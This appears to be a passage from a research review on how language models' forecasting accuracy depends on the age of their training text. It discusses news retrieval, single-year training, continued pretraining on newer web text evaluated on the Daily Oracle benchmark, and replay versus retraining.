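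News can still make forecasts worse. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four models up to ten news snippets for each of 150 questions from prediction markets. GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance questions rose from 40% to 68%, but DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on entertainment questions fell from 68% to 40%. Each topic had only 25 questions, so chance could account for many of the smaller differences. Averaged over all topics and models, accuracy fell slightly, from 63.7% to 62.2%. GPT-5 was the only model that improved overall, from 62.7% to 66%.

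Some mistakes came from the retrieved articles. One model correctly predicted that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June 2025, then switched to the wrong answer after it was given headlines describing such an increase as likely. Another was asked whether applications would open for MATS, an academic program. The search returned news about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model answered about that event instead.

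Small models have particular trouble using news. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, compared how models and human forecasters changed their predictions after a news story. The models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, similar to several in Daily Oracle. Their forecasts moved in the same direction as the human forecasts, or stayed the same when the human forecasts did, in only 22–35% of cases. The two larger reasoning models agreed with people less often when they were also given all the earlier stories.

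Daily Oracle's poor retrieval results for some models therefore probably understate how much current systems can gain from news. It is still unknown whether good search would also stop accuracy from declining over the years, because none of these later studies tests a single model with search on events spanning several years. The questions in *OracleProto* cover only about six months of 2026.

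## What training on newer text changes

Dai and colleagues recommended continued pretraining but left testing it to future work. A test has to change a model's training text while keeping everything else the same. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 come close to this. One trained small models from scratch on text from single years. The other trained existing models further on newer text and tested them on Daily Oracle's questions.

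### Models trained on a single year of text

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, used three large collections of web pages, the longest covering 2013 to 2025. They trained a separate model for each year in each collection, then tested every model on unseen text from every year. The models were tiny by current standards, with 411 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns.

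They measured loss, the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better. From this they calculated excess loss:

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

L(s, t) is the loss that a model trained on text from year s has on text from year t. If a model trained on 2015 text has a loss of 3.1 on 2020 text, and a model trained on 2020 text has a loss of 3.0 on the same text, the first model's excess loss is 0.1.

In all three collections, excess loss grew steadily with the number of years between training and test. It was also larger when an old model was tested on newer text, as in forecasting, than when a new model was tested on equally distant older text.

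The design isolates the effect of the data's age much better than Daily Oracle's comparisons can, because all the models have the same structure, settings and amount of training text. Subtracting L(t, t) also removes differences in difficulty between years, since text that is hard to predict raises both losses.

However, a page's "year" is the year a crawler collected it. In 2017 Common Crawl began to cover far more websites, and the number of sites in the three collections doubled or tripled, so some of the excess loss comes from a different selection of websites. The asymmetry may arise because a crawl from 2020 contains many pages written years earlier, while a crawl from 2013 contains nothing from later years.

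Loss, like perplexity, is a poor guide to forecasting accuracy. A model can get slightly worse at predicting a page's style without getting worse at predicting whether a bill will pass.

### Newer text tested on Daily Oracle

*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* covers six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters: two OLMo2 models from the Allen Institute for AI, three Llama models from Meta, and Google's Gemma-3-1B. The knowledge cutoff is August 2024 for Gemma and December 2023 for the others. The researchers trained each model further on web pages that Common Crawl collected after its cutoff, up to June 2025. The pages came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection filtered for educational value. The main set had 6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and a less strictly filtered one had 40 billion.

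The researchers then compared the original and updated models on Daily Oracle questions from January 2020 to June 2025, without supplying news articles. Their main measure was macro-F1. For each possible answer, such as "Yes", they calculated

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the model's "Yes" answers that are right, and R is the share of the questions with the answer "Yes" that it gets right. Macro-F1 is the average over all possible answers. A model that always says "Yes" to an evenly split set of questions has an accuracy of 50%, but a macro-F1 of only 0.33, because its F1 for "No" is zero.

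The first three columns of figures show changes in macro-F1. The last column shows the share of post-cutoff true/false questions on which the model's answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

| Model | Before cutoff | After cutoff | After all training text | Gained / lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | +0.06 | +0.09 | +0.059 | 25.3 / 13.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B | +0.04 | +0.07 | +0.028 | 20.6 / 15.6 |
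| OLMo2-1B | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.017 | 21.5 / 16.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.049 | 18.1 / 13.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.007 | 16.0 / 14.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.023 | 10.7 / 11.8 |

Training on newer text raised macro-F1 by an average of 0.043 on questions from after the cutoff and 0.027 on earlier ones. Each model's average over thirteen general tests, including science questions and arithmetic, stayed within 0.01 of its original value, although the OLMo2 models lost about six points on a test of common sense.

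Some of the improvement comes from a better balance between true and false answers. Gemma-3-1B's macro-F1 on later true/false questions rose from 0.49 to 0.60 at its best setting, but its accuracy rose only from 56% to 60%. The original model evidently gave one answer too often, and further training partly corrected this.

Despite the net gains, models also got many questions wrong that they had previously answered correctly. OLMo2-7B corrected its answers to 25.3% of the later true/false questions but lost correct answers on 13.1%. Across 191 comparisons covering different models and settings, each additional correct answer came with about 0.6 additional losses.

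A model can lose a correct answer without losing knowledge, though. If it guessed at random both times, 25% of true/false questions would change from wrong to right and 25% from right to wrong. OLMo2-7B was originally right on only 54% of these questions, so many of the answers it lost were probably lucky guesses.

The exact figures are also uncertain. The reported gains and losses imply that the model's accuracy rose by 12.2 points on later true/false questions and 16.7 points on earlier ones, but the accuracies reported in the same paper rose by only about 9 and 7 points.

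### Newer knowledge or better forecasts

The new text and the main set of questions both end in June 2025, so an updated model may have read about the outcome of almost any event in the questions. If so, a correct answer shows that the update added knowledge, which is useful but isn't evidence that the model can forecast.

Only about 1% of Daily Oracle's questions come from articles in the 6-billion-token training set. The researchers also wrote questions from articles that were in the training set, and the models improved about as much on those as on Daily Oracle. Memorization of the source articles is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, but the models could still have learned the outcomes from other pages about the same events.

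Another set of questions, written from pages published after all the training text, comes closest to a forecasting test. Five of the six models improved on these questions, and the average gain across all six was 0.028. Some of the individual changes are small enough to be noise, since retraining two of the models shifted their scores by up to 0.015.

This average is almost the same as the gain of 0.027 on questions from before the cutoff, so the extra training may have made the models better at such questions regardless of date. The researchers explain the gain on earlier questions differently, though both explanations could be true. They say that new crawls revisit many old pages, which refreshes a model's knowledge of the past.

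In a smaller experiment in the appendix, the researchers updated Llama-3.2-3B in three steps, each with half a year of text. After each step, they tested it on every period. The table shows its macro-F1.

| Questions from | Original | Text to mid-2024 | Text to end of 2024 | Text to mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 0.536 | 0.552 | 0.550 | 0.535 |
| First half of 2024 | 0.482 | 0.506 | 0.512 | 0.503 |
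| Second half of 2024 | 0.505 | 0.535 | 0.538 | 0.545 |
| First half of 2025 | 0.507 | 0.566 | 0.576 | 0.589 |

The first update raised the model's score on questions from the first half of 2025 by 0.059, although the model had still seen no text from after June 2024. All three updates together raised the score by 0.082, so most of this model's improvement on the newest questions cannot come from reading about the events.

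It is less clear that newer knowledge of the world explains the improvement. The gain from the first update rose from 0.024 for events in the first half of 2024 to 0.030 for the second half and 0.059 for early 2025. If newer knowledge were the explanation, the gain should have been largest for events that the update covered or that followed soon afterwards.

The switch to GPT-4o as the question writer in October 2024 may be part of the reason. Before any extra training, Gemma-3-1B correctly answered 38% of multiple-choice questions from before its cutoff and 44% of those from after it. Nearly all the later questions date from after the switch. A model should not do better on events it has never read about, so the new multiple-choice questions were probably easier. This strengthens the suspicion that GPT-4o's questions caused the late rise in Daily Oracle's multiple-choice scores.

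Researchers could separate these explanations by training a second copy of each model on the same amount of equally good text from before the model's cutoff. If that copy improved just as much on the newest questions, the age of the text would not matter.

### Choosing the best learning rate

The researchers tried several learning rates, which control how much each training step changes a model's parameters, for most models and reported the best result. They do not describe a separate set of questions for choosing the learning rate, so they appear to have chosen it using the same scores they report. Picking the best of several noisy results this way exaggerates the gain.

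This probably helped the results a little but does not explain them. The paper lists only one rate for OLMo2-7B, the model that improved most. All four rates for Llama-3.2-3B gave an average macro-F1 of 0.53 or 0.54 across the whole benchmark, compared with 0.51 for the original. The choice of rate could have helped Gemma-3-1B most, since its eleven rates gave averages from 0.45 to 0.51, compared with 0.46 for the original.

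The researchers also trained three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on newer text, reusing the learning rate they had chosen for Llama rather than searching for a new one. Macro-F1 on later questions rose by between 0.028 and 0.054. Alibaba does not publish a training cutoff for these models, so the researchers assumed December 2023, and some of the later events may have been in the original training data.

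### Tests that show no decline

Scores do not always fall as the test material gets newer. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released in 2026, on StreamingQA, a set of questions about news articles. Both scored higher on questions about later articles. But on SCIDOCA, where a model has to match gaps in a scientific paper with the works it cites, both did worse on later papers.

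Neither result is much evidence about forecasting. The StreamingQA articles date from 2007 to 2020, long before GPT-5.6's release, so the questions test memory. The rise may have occurred because more was written online about later events. The SCIDOCA papers run from 2012 to 2025, and the model has to choose from all the works a paper cites. If later papers have longer reference lists, the task gets harder for models of any age.

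*Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) compared models' accuracy on questions from before and after their training cutoffs. A language model wrote the 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics papers, and each question needs at least five steps of reasoning. The eight models tested were on average 2.19 percentage points more accurate on questions from after their cutoffs than on earlier ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 3.78 points.

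The result changed when the questions asked for missing words in the papers' abstracts. On one set of papers, three models' accuracy fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points after their cutoffs. On another set, accuracy fell by 0.7 to 2.3 points for three models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that when a language model rewrites the source text, it disguises the text enough that having seen the original no longer gives a model an advantage.

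A language model also writes Daily Oracle's questions, and accuracy on those does decline, so rewriting cannot be the whole explanation. The content of the questions probably matters more, because a model can work out the consequences of a theorem without having read the paper but cannot deduce who won an election. The decline on Daily Oracle is therefore evidence about questions that depend on current events, and gives little reason to expect old models to get worse at mathematics.

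### Retraining or continuing

To update a model, developers can train a new one from scratch or continue training the old one. Continuing takes less compute but risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites much of what the model had learned.

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, compared updating a model with retraining it from scratch, using 114 crawls of the web from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on the crawls in order, and trained seven others from scratch at intervals of about two years. The best updating method overall devoted half of each update to text from earlier crawls, a technique called replay, and lowered the learning rate over the years. It predicted general web text about as well as the retrained models did, with 2.6 times less computation.

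In *TiC-LM*, models trained without replay became much worse at predicting text from older crawls. This seems to conflict with the Daily Oracle experiment, where scores on earlier questions rose without any deliberate replay. Only about 30–40% of the web addresses in each crawl used in that experiment were new, so the new text contained plenty of old material, which may have acted as replay. But the crawls in *TiC-LM* also revisit old pages, and its models still forgot more over time.

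The length of the experiments may explain the difference, since one covers about 15 months of new text and the other eleven years. The measure matters too, since the models in *TiC-LM* did nearly as well on facts from Wikipedia without replay as with it. The saving in computation may not carry over to forecasting, because Li and colleagues measured how well models predicted text. They did so because versions of their time-based tests that scored accuracy were too noisy.

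### Which text to use, and how often

The right amount of old text depends on the subject. In *TiC-LM*, replaying old text helped with a mathematics forum and with NumPy, a programming library from the 1990s. It hurt with the programming forum Stack Overflow and with PyTorch, a library first released in 2016, because much of the replayed text was out of date or older than PyTorch.

Thomas and colleagues found a similar difference between subjects. They gave their small models extra training on scientific papers from a single year, then tested them on papers from the following year. Training on papers from the latest available year always worked best for medicine, but it worked best in only 12 of 18 cases for arXiv, an online archive mainly for physics, mathematics and computer science. For both, papers from five years earlier did worse than current ones. They suggest using less text from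 older years, but not discarding it altogether.

The order of the training text also matters. Developers usually shuffle pages from all years together. *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training* (Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues, 2026) compares one model with 6 billion parameters, trained on shuffled pages from 2020 to 2024, with another trained on pages from 2018 to 2025 in date order. The researchers tested both on facts that change, such as who coaches a basketball team. The shuffled model did best on facts from 2015 and 2020 and scored close to chance on those from 2024, although its training text included that year. The ordered model was more accurate on recent facts but had lost more of the older ones. The two performed about equally well on general tests.

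The ordered model had an advantage because it was also trained on pages from 2025, many of which would mention the events of 2024. However, Fabre and colleagues also tested versions saved after each year of training, and each version did best on the year before its text ended. The shuffled model was probably weaker because web pages keep repeating older facts, which fits the decline that Daily Oracle's models show before their cutoffs. The result also supports continued pretraining, which puts the newest text last.

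In the Daily Oracle experiment, training on the 40-billion-token set worked no better than training on the 6-billion-token set for Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, and only slightly better for OLMo2-1B. The researchers tracked two models' scores during training, and both stopped improving within the first third. Models with more original training per parameter tended to gain less, but with only six models this pattern could be chance.

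Short updates are therefore practical, but nobody has compared monthly and yearly updates on forecasting questions. After three half-yearly updates, Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.589 on the newest questions, while a single update with the same text scored 0.591. Splitting the update did not improve the final score, but it made a partly updated model available a year earlier. For a chatbot, each update also requires repeating the later training that teaches the model to follow instructions. The gains on recent questions remained after this training in both models the researchers tested, OLMo2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.
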